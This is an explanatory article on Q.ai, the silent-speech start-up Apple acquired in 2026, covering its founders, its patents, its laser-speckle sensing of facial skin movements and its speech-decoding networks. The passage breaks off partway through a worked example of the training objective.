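# Q.ai's silent-speech technology: reading words and emotion from small movements of facial skin

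## What Apple bought and what is publicly known about it

Q.ai is an Israeli start-up that develops technology for reading speech, including silent speech, from small facial movements. Apple bought the company in January 2026. Q.ai's patents, which carry its legal name, Q (Cue) Ltd., describe an earpiece or a pair of glasses that shines light on the wearer's cheek, measures skin movements that the eye may miss, and uses them to compute the words the wearer is forming. The patents also describe using these measurements to identify the wearer, take their pulse and estimate their emotional state.

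Q.ai worked in secret from its founding until the sale and has never sold a product. Public information about the company comes from patent documents, a few sentences from Apple, posts by investors, and press reports based mostly on those sources. Reports that its technology can assess emotions, for instance, trace back to one sentence in a patent abstract.

### The founders and PrimeSense

Aviad Maizels, Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya founded Q.ai in 2022. The entry *Q (CUE)* in Startupim's database of start-ups lists the three founders under the name that appears on the patents. It places the company in Ramat Gan, near Tel Aviv, and describes its product as being in research and development.

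Maizels, the chief executive, had sold an earlier company, PrimeSense, to Apple in 2013 for $360 million. Biometric Update's *Apple acquires facial expression, detection specialist, co-founder linked to Face ID* describes PrimeSense's method, "light coding". A projector casts coded near-infrared light, which is invisible to the eye, over a scene. An ordinary image sensor records how the light falls on objects, and software calculates the scene's three-dimensional shape. Microsoft used PrimeSense's design and chip in Kinect, the motion sensor for its Xbox 360 console. At Apple, the technology became a foundation of Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognizing its owner's face.

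This history explains much of the interest in Q.ai. Face ID and the devices in Q.ai's patents both shine light on a face and analyze the reflection. Face ID measures the shape of the whole face, but Q.ai's sensor would have to follow tiny movements of one patch of skin. Apple released Face ID in 2017, four years after it bought PrimeSense, which gives a rough idea of timing.

Wexler, the chief technology officer, previously ran research and development at OrCam on a small computer-vision device that clips onto eyeglasses, according to UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai*. He also worked on sound there. Trea's *Yonatan Wexler*, a list of his patents, includes several from OrCam on hearing aids with voice recognition and on turning down one voice among several. Barliya had built self-driving systems and worked on lunar spacecraft with SpaceIL, according to *Making Technology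 Disappear*, a post by GV, the venture capital firm formerly called Google Ventures.

GV and the Israeli firm Aleph led Q.ai's first funding round in 2022, and Kleiner Perkins led the next in 2023. Mamoon Hamid, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, is one of the few outsiders to have written about the technology. In *Celebrating Q*, Hamid (2026) says he had not thought it possible yet, and quotes Wexler as writing that the team took three and a half years to turn "a scifi concept into a product". The post is fair evidence that Q.ai had something to demonstrate, but Hamid's firm had a stake in the company and he gives no vocabulary size, error rate or test conditions, so it is hard to judge from the post how well the technology worked.

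### The purchase

Apple confirmed the deal on 29 January 2026. It disclosed no terms, Reuters reported in *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai* (Nellis, 2026), and the price remains uncertain. A single source told Reuters the deal was worth about $1.6 billion. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the terms for a figure "close to $2bn", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple acquires AI audio startup Q.ai said to be worth nearly $2bn*.

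Either figure makes Q.ai Apple's second-largest known acquisition, behind the headphone maker Beats ($3 billion in 2014) and ahead of Intel's smartphone modem business ($1 billion in 2019). GV, an investor that would know the terms, also calls it the second-largest. MacRumors' *Apple Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever This Year* (2026) still ranked it second in July.

About 100 employees, including the founders, moved to Apple. That number comes from the same Reuters report, which Cybart quotes at length in *Apple Acquires Q, The Key Q Patent*.

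Apple did not say what it would do with the technology. It said that Q.ai had found new ways to apply machine learning, both to recognizing whispers and to improving sound in difficult surroundings. Both uses involve sound that a microphone can pick up, at least in part. Apple did not mention recognizing silently mouthed words, the ability that most headlines focused on.

Johny Srouji, who runs Apple's hardware technologies, said Q.ai was finding "new and creative ways to use imaging and machine learning". The word "imaging" is Apple's only public hint that the technology involves light or cameras as well as microphones. Six Colors' *Apple acquires audio AI startup for $2 billion* (2026) reprints a statement in which Maizels spoke of "realizing the full potential of what we've created".

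These few words are still more than Apple offered in 2013, when it answered questions about PrimeSense with its stock sentence about buying smaller companies from time to time. Cybart, an analyst who follows Apple, thinks Q.ai's technology will very probably reach Apple products. That is a reasonable guess given the price, but Apple has not promised it.

### Silent speech and silent speech interfaces

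Silent speech is words that a person forms with the muscles of speech but without audible sound. When someone mouths "call me later" across a library, for example, their lips, tongue and jaw move roughly as they would if the words were spoken aloud. A silent speech interface is a device that measures signs of those movements, or of the muscle activity behind them, and turns them into text, a command or an artificial voice. A person could use one on a train to dictate a private message or ask an assistant such as Apple's Siri a question without the next passenger hearing.

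Whispering differs from silent speech because it is audible. The speaker pushes breath through the mouth while the vocal folds stay still, and a nearby microphone can record the sound. Inner speech also differs from silent speech, because the person thinks the words without intending to articulate them.

Researchers built silent speech interfaces long before Q.ai existed, often with electrodes. The usual technique is electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles through the skin of the face or neck. The MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Wearable Non-Invasive Silent Speech Interface* describes one such system, which picks up low-voltage signals while the wearer articulates words internally, even without visible movement. AlterEgo, an MIT project of this kind, became a company in early 2025. Its device sits on the jaw and neck. NASA developed a system with sensors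 on the sides of the throat to help astronauts communicate in loud surroundings or inside helmets.

Q.ai's patents point to a sensor that needs no electrodes on the face. Ynetnews' *The silent breakthrough* says the company's "likely" breakthrough is replacing attached sensors with optical ones. UploadVR, assuming the patents are a fair guide, draws a similar conclusion. Neither outlet reports having seen a device.

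The same Ynetnews article suggests that users might control Apple's products "possibly even through thought", and the Kleiner Perkins investment memo that Hamid excerpts mentions a "thought-based input device". The patents don't support this if "thought" means inner speech that leaves the face still, because a light sensor aimed at a cheek can register only what reaches the skin.

### How to read a patent

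Much of what follows relies on patents. A patent begins as an application to a government office for exclusive rights to an invention. The specification, the long descriptive part, usually covers many versions of the invention, called embodiments. Only the numbered claims at the end define what the owner may stop others from making, using or selling.

A patent's claims can be much narrower than its description. Q (Cue)'s specifications allow for either coherent light, such as a laser's, or ordinary light. If a claim requires a coherent light source, a rival's device that uses an ordinary lamp generally falls outside that claim, even if it otherwise closely resembles the description.

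The US patent office normally publishes an application about eighteen months after the earliest filing date the application relies on, whether or not an examiner has approved anything. The examiner compares the claims with older documents and allows or rejects them, often over several rounds. Trea's list and Patent Leaderboard's *Avi Barliya* together show at least 18 patents granted to Q (Cue) between February 2024 and June 2025. In November 2023, the company also filed an application for using facial micromovements to verify that a communication is authentic. Prosecution Insights' *Using Facial Micromovements to Verify Communications Authenticity* shows that application in its seventh round in April 2026, still rejected for obviousness.

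A grant means that the examiner found the claims new, not obvious, and adequately described, but it is little evidence of how well the invention works. According to Prosecution Insights, an examiner rejected another applicant's claims to a silent-speech system because a 2020 research paper, *Digital Voicing of Silent Speech*, had already described what they covered. The number of words either system got wrong was irrelevant to whether the idea was new. US law requires a specification to teach a skilled reader how to make and use the invention, but the patent office does not ordinarily ask for a working model or accuracy measurements.

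Q (Cue)'s specifications use the word "may" throughout, as in "some disclosed embodiments may include", a phrase from a passage that Trea reproduces. Lawyers write this way so that the document covers versions the company has only imagined as well as those it has built. When a specification states that a processor "may" extract a wearer's emotional state, it shows that Q.ai thought of this and wanted it on record. Experiments are needed to show whether any prototype has done it and how often it was right.

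### The patent application "filed last year"

Most news stories about the purchase mention one patent document. Reuters, in a report that Cybart quotes, said it was filed "last year" and described a method that uses tiny movements of the facial skin. The method would detect voiced or mouthed speech, identify the speaker, and estimate that person's emotions, pulse, breathing rate and other signs. Other outlets repeated the date. Biometric Update, for example, wrote that the company filed "a patent in 2025".

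Reuters's description closely matches the abstract of US 2025/0036734 A1, *Interpreting Facial Skin Movements from Light Reflections* (Wexler, 2025). The application lists what a processor may extract from movements of the skin: words spoken silently or aloud, the person's identity, an emotional state, a heart rate, a respiration rate, and any other biometric, emotional or speech-related indicator. Reuters lists the same items in the same order. Q (Cue) filed the application on 10 October 2024, and the patent office published it on 30 January 2025, a day less than a year before Apple confirmed the deal. So "filed last year" probably should have said "published last year".

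However, the match does not identify a single document. Justia's *Patents Assigned to Q (CUE) LTD*, which shortens long abstracts, shows the same three opening sentences for eleven applications, all filed within nine days of each other.

| Publication number | Title | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| US 2025/0028804 | Silent voice control based on facial skin micromovements | 3 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0028806 | Intermediary authentication using facial micromovements | 9 October 2024 |
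| US 2025/0028807 | Using facial skin movements to detect subvocalized phonemes | 9 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0028808 | Providing voice assistant to authorized users | 9 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0029611 | Identifying attention-associated interactions … | 9 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0036730 | Extracting reactions to content from facial micromovements | 10 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0036731 | Projecting light pattern to convey information … | 10 October 2024 |
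| US 2025/0036732 | Correcting speech impairment based on facial movements | 10 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0036733 | Vocalization of facial micromovements customized to listener | 10 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0036734 | Interpreting facial skin movements from light reflections | 10 October 2024 |
| US 2025/0036735 | Detecting and utilizing facial micromovements | 11 October 2024 |

The sentence that Reuters paraphrased directly follows the three sentences that these applications share, so any of the eleven may contain it. A related application was reportedly filed on 5 May 2025, which would fit the word "filed" literally. US 2025/0036734 is therefore the best candidate and probably the right one.

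The application's general description also opens the abstract of a patent that Q (Cue) applied for in November 2023 and received in October 2024, according to Justia. Someone reading the news in January 2026 could easily have mistaken the application for a report on the company's latest work, but that description was already more than two years old.

### Apple's product plans up to December 2026

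By early December 2026 Apple had announced no product that uses Q.ai's technology. Forecasts of such products come from people who have read the patents. In January 2026, 9to5Mac translated an article by the Israeli site Geektime, which inferred from the filings that a headset could monitor the cheek and jaw and let its wearer talk to Siri with lip movements alone. Geektime expected the technology in smart glasses, in earbuds such as AirPods, or in both. UploadVR added Apple's Vision headsets and suggested putting the sensor in the AirPods' stems. These suggestions are sensible, and a stem does point down along the cheek, but they describe where the parts would fit, not what Apple has decided.

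A later leak supports the AirPods idea less than it appears to. In mid-2026, Open Magazine's *Apple's Next Big Gadget Might Be Watching You Through Your Ears* relayed reports that Apple was developing AirPods with small cameras in the stems, for release in 2027. TechSpot's *Leaked video shows Apple's camera-equipped AirPods identifying a book by sight* (2026) describes code and a short video for an unreleased product labelled B790, found that August in a near-final test version of the Mac operating system. The earbuds in the video use Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for recognizing what is in a camera's view. Gizchina's *Apple's Camera-Equipped AirPods Just Leaked, and They Can See What You See* (2026) presents them as a way to give Siri a view of the wearer's surroundings.

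The code also indicates that each earbud takes its own image and that the system then synchronizes the two, according to Bonk (2026) in *We have more details on Apple's camera-equipped AirPods*. AppleInsider's *AirPod cameras will detect people, and warn about image capture* (2026) reports that the cameras can detect people and that a status light gives warning when they capture an image. The published summaries of these leaks mention neither Q.ai nor the wearer's skin. A camera that looks outward at a book also has a different function from the sensor in Q.ai's patents, which has to detect light returning from the wearer's cheek. Apple could put both into one earbud, but nothing in the leak suggests that it has.

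Apple also bought Sonera, a Californian start-up, in a separate deal that could also be confused with the Q.ai purchase. The Sonera deal became public in September 2026 through a notice on the European Commission's website. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Startup Working on 'Breakthrough Sensing Technology'* (2026) reports that Sonera's sensors measure magnetic fields generated by the brain and body, without direct contact with the skin. Sonera described its output as neural data, whereas Q.ai's patents concern light reflected from the face.

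## How laser light reveals small movements of the skin

### Facial skin micromovements

The sensor in Q.ai's patents tracks "facial skin micromovements". Q (Cue) defines these, in a long specification shared by many of its patents, as movements of facial skin that a sensor may detect but the naked eye may miss. They range in size from micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) to millimetres and last from a fraction of a second to several seconds. One may involve less than a square centimetre of skin, or even less than a hundredth of a square millimetre.

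The definition of micromovements includes small movements that are part of a visible one, such as a smile. A person who mouths words with ordinary effort therefore makes many micromovements that a bystander could also see. A wearer who barely moves their lips would benefit more from the technology, but their words would be much harder to read.

Many facial muscles attach to skin at one end, so the skin moves when they contract. The specification lists several muscles to watch. The zygomaticus runs from the cheekbone to the corner of the mouth and lifts it in a smile, and the risorius draws the same corner sideways. The orbicularis oris surrounds the lips and closes or rounds them. The levator labii superioris alaeque nasi, a small muscle beside the nose, raises the upper lip. The buccinator forms the deep wall of the cheek, and the genioglossus, behind the chin, pushes the tongue forward.

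Several of these muscles cross the cheek or meet at the corner of the mouth, so rounding the lips for "oo" or spreading them for "ee" pulls on skin a few centimetres away. Lowering the jaw also stretches this skin. In one version of the device, the processor treats skin close to the zygomaticus or risorius as the stronger indicator of speech and ignores an area farther away.

Tongue movements are harder to detect. Q (Cue) writes that they may also show in the skin, but the tongue doesn't pull on the cheek directly, so its movements have to reach the surface through the jaw, the floor of the mouth or pressure from inside. The sounds "t" and "k" differ mainly in which part of the tongue touches the roof of the mouth, so a cheek sensor would probably confuse them more often than "oo" and "ee".

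### Why the pattern moves when the skin tilts

Even smooth skin is rough on the scale of a wavelength of light, so each tiny part of a spot lit by a laser scatters light in many directions. The waves reaching any point on a sensor have travelled slightly different distances. They produce a bright point where their crests coincide and a dark one where crests meet troughs and cancel out. Together these points form a speckle pattern, which Diazdelacruz (2018), in *Adaptive aperture defocused digital speckle photography*, calls a unique signature of the surface. Ordinary lamplight mixes many wavelengths with no fixed phase relation, so its patterns change too fast to see and average out. Q (Cue)'s patents use the term "secondary speckle pattern" for the pattern in light reflected from the skin.

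*Multi-windowed defocused speckle photographic system for tilt measurement* compares the rough surface to a large set of tiny mirrors, each facing a slightly different way. If the skin tilts, all the mirrors turn through the same angle, and the whole pattern of bright and dark points slides across the sensor nearly unchanged. Turning a mirror turns its reflection by twice the angle, so the shift is twice the tilt multiplied by the distance to the sensor.

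Suppose an infrared laser with a wavelength of 0.9 micrometres, which is within the range Q (Cue) gives, lights a spot 1 millimetre wide, and the sensor is 10 millimetres away. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, gives a simple rule for the size of a speckle grain: divide the wavelength by the angle that the lit spot spans as seen from the sensor. For a small angle, this gives:

grain size ≈ 0.9 µm × 10 mm ÷ 1 mm = 9 µm

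Now let the skin tilt by one thousandth of a radian, or about 0.06 degrees:

shift = 2 × 10 mm × 0.001 = 0.02 mm = 20 µm

That tilt raises one edge of the spot only 1 micrometre above the other, which is too little to show in an ordinary photograph of the cheek. The pattern moves twenty times as far, or about two grains. According to Diazdelacruz, the best grain size is about two pixels, so the shift would be about four pixels. Software can locate a pattern to within a fraction of a pixel.

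The example assumes that tilt alone determines the shift. According to *Remote Photoacoustic Sensing Using Single Speckle Analysis*, this is true only if the sensor is far enough away. The minimum distance is the square of the spot's width divided by four times the wavelength, or about 28 centimetres here. No earpiece holds a sensor that far from the face, but a sensor at the focal plane of a lens receives the pattern as it would look from a great distance. Diazdelacruz's formulas for this arrangement use the focal length in place of the distance. With a 10-millimetre lens, they give the same 20-micrometre shift and a slightly larger grain, about 11 micrometres, because they include a factor of 1.22 for a round spot. Q (Cue)'s detector has a lens.

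Experiments with hard or taut surfaces show how sensitive the method can be. In *Event2Audio*, Cai, Galor and colleagues (2025) pointed a 4.5-milliwatt green laser at a loudspeaker and recovered a tone that rose from 0 to 5,000 hertz (vibrations per second). They could also tell a tone of 440 hertz from one of 441. They used an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. Keeping the camera slightly out of focus, they explain, makes it respond mainly to the surface's tilt and hardly at all to sideways or in-and-out movements. However, they had stuck reflective tape on the loudspeaker to strengthen the pattern.

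Skin stretches and wrinkles as it moves. *Noninvasive blood glucose sensing by secondary speckle pattern artificial intelligence analyses* notes that in soft tissue all three kinds of movement occur together and cannot be separated, although its analysis then treats tilt as the important one. On a cheek, the pattern will therefore slide and also rearrange somewhat. This probably matters less for speech than for engineering measurements, because a neural network that learns from examples doesn't need the exact angle of the skin, as long as the signal looks similar each time the wearer forms the same word.

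Other researchers have used speckle to follow muscle movement under the skin. *Analysis of swallowing in infants and adults using speckle pattern analysis* used a laser aimed at the neck and an out-of-focus camera to track the pattern. This makes Q.ai's choice of sensor credible, but a swallow is one large, distinctive movement, while reading speech requires distinguishing many small, similar ones.

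### The earpiece and the glasses

A Q (Cue) patent application, *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* (2023), describes the device. A clip over the ear holds an earphone, and a short arm carries an optical sensing head beside the cheek, about where a headset would have its microphone. The head contains a laser and a camera chip. A patterned optical element splits the laser beam into an array of spots on the skin, and each spot shows how one small area moves.

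The sensing head stays at least 5 millimetres from the face, and possibly 2 centimetres or more. The spots cover at least 1 square centimetre, though the application says that more than 4 can be an advantage, and the camera's field of view is at least 60 degrees wide. These three minimums are incompatible, because a camera pointed straight at the skin from 5 millimetres, with a square 60-degree view, captures a patch less than 6 millimetres across, or about a third of a square centimetre. To capture a full square centimetre, it would have to move back to about 9 millimetres or widen its view to 90 degrees.

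One camera can follow several spots at once. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) describes a system that projects a grid of laser points onto containers and films them with a single out-of-focus camera. By reading out only six regions of six pixels each, the system samples the vibrations 57,000 times a second, far faster than reading silent speech is likely to require.

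In a second version, the clip attaches to a pair of glasses. Optional electrodes touch the skin at the nose and temples and add EMG signals to the optical ones. Extra sensing heads can measure other parts of the face, such as the area around the eyes. The third version is a phone with the sensor built in, which the user holds near the face.

The application also describes a version that fits the sensing head and its circuitry into the stem of wireless earphones "such as AirPods". It was published in July 2023, two and a half years before Apple's purchase of Q.ai, so commentators who later suggested building the sensor into AirPods were repeating Q.ai's own idea. According to the application, a sensor in the stem would be slightly farther from the skin and would typically have a narrow view. Without an arm reaching toward the mouth, it might have to work with less of the cheek, or with a part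 that moves less.

### From an image to a signal

The same application describes a camera image of about 1.5 million pixels. Most are black because the exposure is so short that only the laser spots register. The processor chooses which spots to use from a list of places on the face, such as the chin, the middle of the jaw and the cheek above the mouth. The list is ranked by usefulness, so a device that can handle only three spots, for example, uses the three that keep the word error rate lowest.

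The processor then crops the image to the area around a chosen spot, which leaves about 18,000 pixels, and turns the faintest of them black to remove noise. It keeps only the central part of the spot, out to a third of its radius, which is a ninth of the area, or about 2,000 pixels. It then averages the brightness of these pixels to get a single number.

The processor repeats these steps for every image. The numbers from one spot, placed in time order, form a signal that rises and falls as the skin moves. A neural network later turns the signals from all the spots into words.

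This greatly reduces the amount of data. At 500 images a second, the camera produces 750 million pixel values a second, but each spot's signal contains only 500 values a second. Q (Cue) suggests doing the early steps on the camera chip or next to it, so the full images never have to travel through the device. An earpiece can easily send a few such signals to a phone over Bluetooth.

Averaging the brightness also discards much of the information that makes speckle so sensitive to movement. The average does not record which way the pattern moved, and it changes only a little as grains cross the edge of the central area. If each grain covers about four pixels, 2,000 pixels hold about 500 grains, and chance differences between sets of grains would change the average by only about 4 or 5 percent. The application describes average brightness as one possible measure and allows for others. The specification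 also mentions finding the amount, direction and acceleration of the skin's movement, which would require more than one brightness value per spot. It is therefore hard to know how closely a working prototype followed this method.

The stated frame rates are also inconsistent. The camera takes about 20 images a second when the wearer is not speaking and between 100 and 200 when the processor detects a movement that suggests speech. Another passage in the same application, on preparing the images, gives 500 images a second as an example.

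A camera can follow vibrations only up to half its frame rate. At 100 to 200 images a second, it can follow movements of up to 50 to 100 hertz, which is more than enough for lips and a jaw that change position several times a second. When a person speaks aloud, the vocal folds typically vibrate at 100 to 250 hertz, and a camera needs about 500 images a second to cover that range. A device meant only for silent speech could use 100 to 200.

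A later step in the application fits the faster rate better. It divides the signal into 27-millisecond windows and analyzes the frequencies in each with a 16-point calculation. A window contains 13 or 14 values at 500 images a second but only two or three at 100, too few for the calculation to be of much use. The passages may describe different versions of the device.

### Apple's earlier design and the European patent

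Apple was working on a similar idea before Q.ai existed. Apple's *Wearable Voice-Induced Vibration Or Silent Gesture Sensor* (2020), a patent application based on an initial filing in May 2019, describes earbuds, headphones, glasses and headsets that detect speech from movements of the skin. The devices use self-mixing interferometry, in which a laser serves as its own detector.

The laser shines on the skin, and some of the light bounces back into the laser and mixes with the light inside. Depending on the distance to the skin, the returning waves are in or out of step with the waves inside the laser, which slightly changes its power or wavelength. A circuit measures this change and calculates how the skin has moved. With 0.9-micrometre light, the waves go in and out of step once for every 0.45 micrometres the skin moves nearer or farther, because the light travels to the skin and back.

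Such a sensor needs no camera and produces little data, which suits an earbud. But each laser measures only how one point moves toward or away from it, while Q.ai's camera records patterns from many points. Apple aimed the beams at places a headphone or glasses frame already covers, including the inside of the ear, the temple and the jaw joint. One example of a silent gesture in the application is forming a word with the jaw and tongue without breathing out. A beam at the jaw joint would mostly register how far the mouth opens, so a few silent commands seem more realistic than dictation. AppleInsider reported in June 2025 that Apple had received a patent on the idea, and gave the example of a mouth movement that means "skip track".

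Q.ai's patent on the speckle design cites Apple's application as background. Maizels, Barliya and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Silent Speech*, set out fourteen claims. They applied for this European patent, EP 4381475 B1, in May 2022, and the European Patent Office published the granted version on 13 May 2026. The first claim covers a device with four elements:

- a bracket that fits the ear;
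- an optical sensing head that the bracket holds near the face;
- circuitry that turns the head's signal into a speech output;
- within the head, a source of coherent light and an array of sensors that detects a secondary speckle pattern from the face.

The last element follows the words "characterized in that", which in European patents normally separate a known combination from what the inventors have added. The claim thus protects the use of speckle for this purpose, but not the general idea of reading speech with a light sensor beside the face. A self-mixing sensor probably would not infringe, since it measures changes in its own laser and has no sensor array to detect a pattern.

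Claim 14 covers a method and is in one way wider than claim 1, because it requires no bracket or earpiece. It could therefore apply to a phone or desktop device that reads silently mouthed words from speckle without touching the skin. The claims in between add optional details to claim 1: the 5-millimetre gap, the electrodes, the change of frame rate, and the 60-degree view together with the 1-square-centimetre area. A rival's device can still fall under claim 1 without them. Anyone may formally oppose a European patent for nine months after its grant, so this one can be opposed until February 2027.

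When Apple bought Q.ai, it gained the speckle method in addition to its own. It has also continued to pursue Q.ai's US patent applications. On 24 November 2026, it received a patent on using a gesture to choose which nearby device gets a silent message, according to Nebula's *Apple patents silent communication via facial muscle movements*.

### Obstacles in daily use

The review *Sensing technologies for silent speech interfaces* compares sensors inside, on and away from the body. It finds that signal quality, robustness and comfort depend on how close the sensor is to the body, how steadily it is coupled to it and how invasive it is. A sensor held in the air beside the cheek is comfortable, but it can move relative to the skin in ways that a glued electrode cannot.

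If the earpiece slips by a millimetre, a 1-millimetre laser spot lands on new skin, which produces an unrelated speckle pattern. Even if the earpiece only rocks by a thousandth of a radian, the pattern shifts about as much as it would if the cheek tilted by that angle, so a single spot can't show which one moved. Q (Cue) proposes a calibration in which the wearer says certain sounds or words aloud while the device compares the optical signal with a microphone's. The device can then prompt the wearer to reposition the sensing head. Using several spots should also help, because a rocking earpiece affects them all similarly, while a lip movement does not.

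Walking shakes both the earpiece and the cheek at every step. People take about two steps a second and speak a few syllables a second, so a simple filter that removed the rhythm of walking would probably remove some speech as well. Q (Cue)'s long specification describes adding motion sensors to the device and separating the part of the reflected signal caused by speech from the part caused by other physical activity, which is then filtered out. This is a sensible aim, but tests on people who are walking are needed to show how well it works. Researchers often avoid the problem, as in *Remote laser-speckle sensing of heart sounds for health assessment and biometric identification*, where the participants sat in a chair.

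A beard scatters the laser light before it reaches the skin, and the hairs move independently of the skin. A beard also covers the chin, the jaw and the area around the mouth, which Q (Cue) lists as useful places. The list also includes the high cheek, which most beards leave bare. A device that chooses the most informative spots could rely on the cheek instead, presumably with some loss of accuracy.

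In sunlight, Q (Cue) uses a very short exposure. According to the 2023 application, with a green laser in daylight, about one four-thousandth of a second is short enough for the laser spots to register while the surrounding skin stays black. The wording suggests that someone tried this, but the application does not specify whether "day light" meant a bright window or direct summer sun. A short exposure dims the laser and the sun equally, so the method works only if the spot is much brighter than the sunlit skin around it. Stronger sunlight requires a stronger laser, which uses more power and makes eye safety harder to ensure.

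The heart-sound researchers made a similar compromise, taking 1,500 images a second because a faster rate would have left the images too unclear with a laser limited to 4 milliwatts, roughly the strength of a laser pointer. Their camera was about a metre away. A sensor a centimetre or two from the cheek can catch a larger share of the reflected light, so it may need a weaker laser. Splitting the beam also reduces the power in each spot. Infrared light adds a risk because people cannot see it and have no reason to blink or look away. The beam would normally hit the wearer's cheek, but an earpiece lying on a table could point at someone's eyes. Switching the laser off whenever the device leaves the ear would remove most of that danger.

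To save the battery, Q (Cue) combines the slow idle rate with a button or touch control, and can light only some of the spots. It also has a patent called *Facial movements wake up wearable*. The idle rate produces 25 times fewer images to process than 500 images a second, but leaves 50 milliseconds between images, about the length of a short consonant. A device that wakes only when it detects mouth movement could therefore miss the start of the first word.

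## How the signal is turned into words

*Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* also describes how Q (Cue) would turn the signals from the laser spots into text. Software reduces short stretches of each signal to a few summary numbers, called features, and a neural network learns which sequences of features go with which words. The patent office granted this application as US 11,922,946 on 5 March 2024, according to Patent Leaderboard.

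The claims published with the application mention a neural network, a dictionary and the context of a conversation, but none requires the particular features or networks described below. Q.ai may have changed its method since 2023, and Apple may change it.

### Fourteen numbers per window

The processor first splits each signal into a low-frequency part, x_low, which contains the slow changes, and a high-frequency part, x_high, which contains the fast ones. It then divides the signal into overlapping 27-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, so a brief event at the edge of one window lies well inside another.

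Five features describe how the signal behaves over time within a window. In the formulas, n is the number of values in the window and Σ means a sum over all of them.

| Feature | Calculation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the low part | (1/n) Σ x_low | The level around which the slow signal sits |
| Power of the low part | (1/n) Σ x_low² | How far the slow signal is from zero |
| Power of the high part | (1/n) Σ x_high² | The strength of the flicker, with peaks counting most |
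| Mean size of the high part | (1/n) Σ \|x_high\| | The typical strength of the flicker |
| Zero-crossing rate of the high part | How often x_high changes sign | How fast the flicker is |

The other nine features come from a 16-point Fourier transform, a calculation that measures how strongly the signal varies at evenly spaced frequencies. It produces sixteen values, but seven duplicate others, which leaves nine. The processor then rescales every feature to have an average of zero and the same spread, so that features with large values don't outweigh the rest.

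In one second of signal, windows start at 0, 10, 20 milliseconds and so on up to 970, because a window starting at 980 would run past the end. That makes 98 windows:

98 windows × 14 features = 1,372 numbers per skin location

1,372 × 6 locations = 8,232 numbers

The six locations listed in the application are the cheek above the mouth, the chin, the middle of the jaw, the cheek below the mouth, the high cheek and the back of the cheek. At 500 images a second, their original signals contain 3,000 values a second, so this step nearly triples the amount of data. It puts the signal in a form that a network can learn from more easily. In the version described, the earpiece calculates the features and sends them to a phone, although sending the original signals would take less radio capacity.

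### Features borrowed from muscle recordings

These features were already in use for EMG. Gaddy and Klein (2020), in *Digital Voicing of Silent Speech*, used eight electrodes on one person's face and neck to convert silently mouthed words into synthetic speech. They used the same five time features, nine frequency features, windows and rescaling, for a total of 112 features per window across the eight electrodes. They took the five time features from a 2006 EMG paper by Jou and colleagues.

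Q (Cue)'s six skin locations also correspond to six of Gaddy and Klein's eight electrode sites, in the same order, leaving out the ones under the chin and on the throat. Since the order follows another team's electrode numbering, Q (Cue) is unlikely to have ranked the locations by usefulness, and the list is probably just an example.

These features may suit electrical signals better than light. Gaddy and Klein sampled their electrodes 1,000 times a second and put the boundary between low and high frequencies at 134 hertz. Muscles produce much electrical activity above that, but lip and jaw movements are much slower. The application does not give a boundary for the optical signal. A rate of 100 to 200 images a second is too slow to capture anything above 100 hertz, so a boundary of 134 hertz would leave the high part empty.

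At 500 images a second the high part would have some content, but the nine Fourier values would be about 31 hertz apart, so nearly all lip and jaw movement would fall into the lowest one. The network would have to detect that movement mainly from changes in the slow features between windows. The flicker could still be useful, since a fast movement sweeps many speckle grains across the measured area and makes the area's brightness vary faster than the skin moves.

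A newer device might use no hand-designed features. *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a general shift from features that engineers choose to features that networks learn from data.

### One network for commands and one for sentences

Q (Cue) describes two networks for different tasks. A classification network chooses one entry from a closed vocabulary, such as a list of commands. It calculates a probability for every entry, and the device can act on the most likely one. This would suit commands like "next song" or "answer the call", but the network can't recognize anything outside its list.

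A sequence-to-sequence network produces sentences of any length. Its encoder condenses the incoming features, and its decoder turns the result into words. The classification network uses the same encoder with a simpler final stage.

The encoder begins with temporal convolution, in which short filters slide along the sequence of features. Each filter responds to a particular brief pattern wherever it occurs, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what closing lips look like at the start and at the end of a sentence. The filters move more than one position at a time, which shortens the sequence.

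The shortened sequence then passes through three layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, and it learns during training what to retain and what to forget. The layers are bidirectional, with one set of units processing the sequence forwards and another backwards, so the network can interpret each moment using what the mouth did before and after it.

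The decoder starts from the encoder's final summary. At each step it takes in the previous word, represented as 150 numbers, and calculates a probability for every possible next word. When it writes whole words, it can only use those in its dictionary. It can also be trained to write phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, which could in principle let it spell out an unfamiliar name.

This design closely resembles the brain-signal decoder in *Machine translation of cortical activity to text with an encoder–decoder framework* (Makin, Moses and Chang, 2020), which used recordings from electrodes on the brains of four epilepsy patients as they read sentences aloud. That network also had temporal convolution, three bidirectional LSTM layers and a 150-number representation of the previous word. Replacing the convolution with an ordinary fully connected layer raised the word error rate eightfold.

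The comparison also helps explain an odd statement in Q (Cue)'s application that the model may use about a hundred convolution layers. If each layer only halved the length of the sequence, seven layers would reduce a second of signal to less than one step. Makin and colleagues used a single layer with 100 filters, and Q (Cue) probably meant the same.

A bidirectional encoder has to wait for the end of a sentence, or at least of a chunk of it, before it can read backwards. That delay is acceptable for dictating an email but awkward in a phone call. Using the later signals can improve accuracy considerably. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) reports that, with EMG from one person speaking aloud, a network that used only past signals got 40.6 percent of words wrong, and one that used the whole sentence got 26.1 percent wrong. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the extra context may not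 explain all of the improvement.

### What training rewards

During training, the processor adjusts the sequence-to-sequence network's internal settings, written θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(y_i | x, y_<i; θ)

Here x is the sequence of features, y_i is the correct word at position i, and y_<i stands for the correct words before it. P is the probability the network assigns to the correct word, given the skin movements and the preceding words. The sum rewards the network for making this probability high for each word.

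Suppose a wearer mouths "call me later" and the network gives the three correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the sum is:

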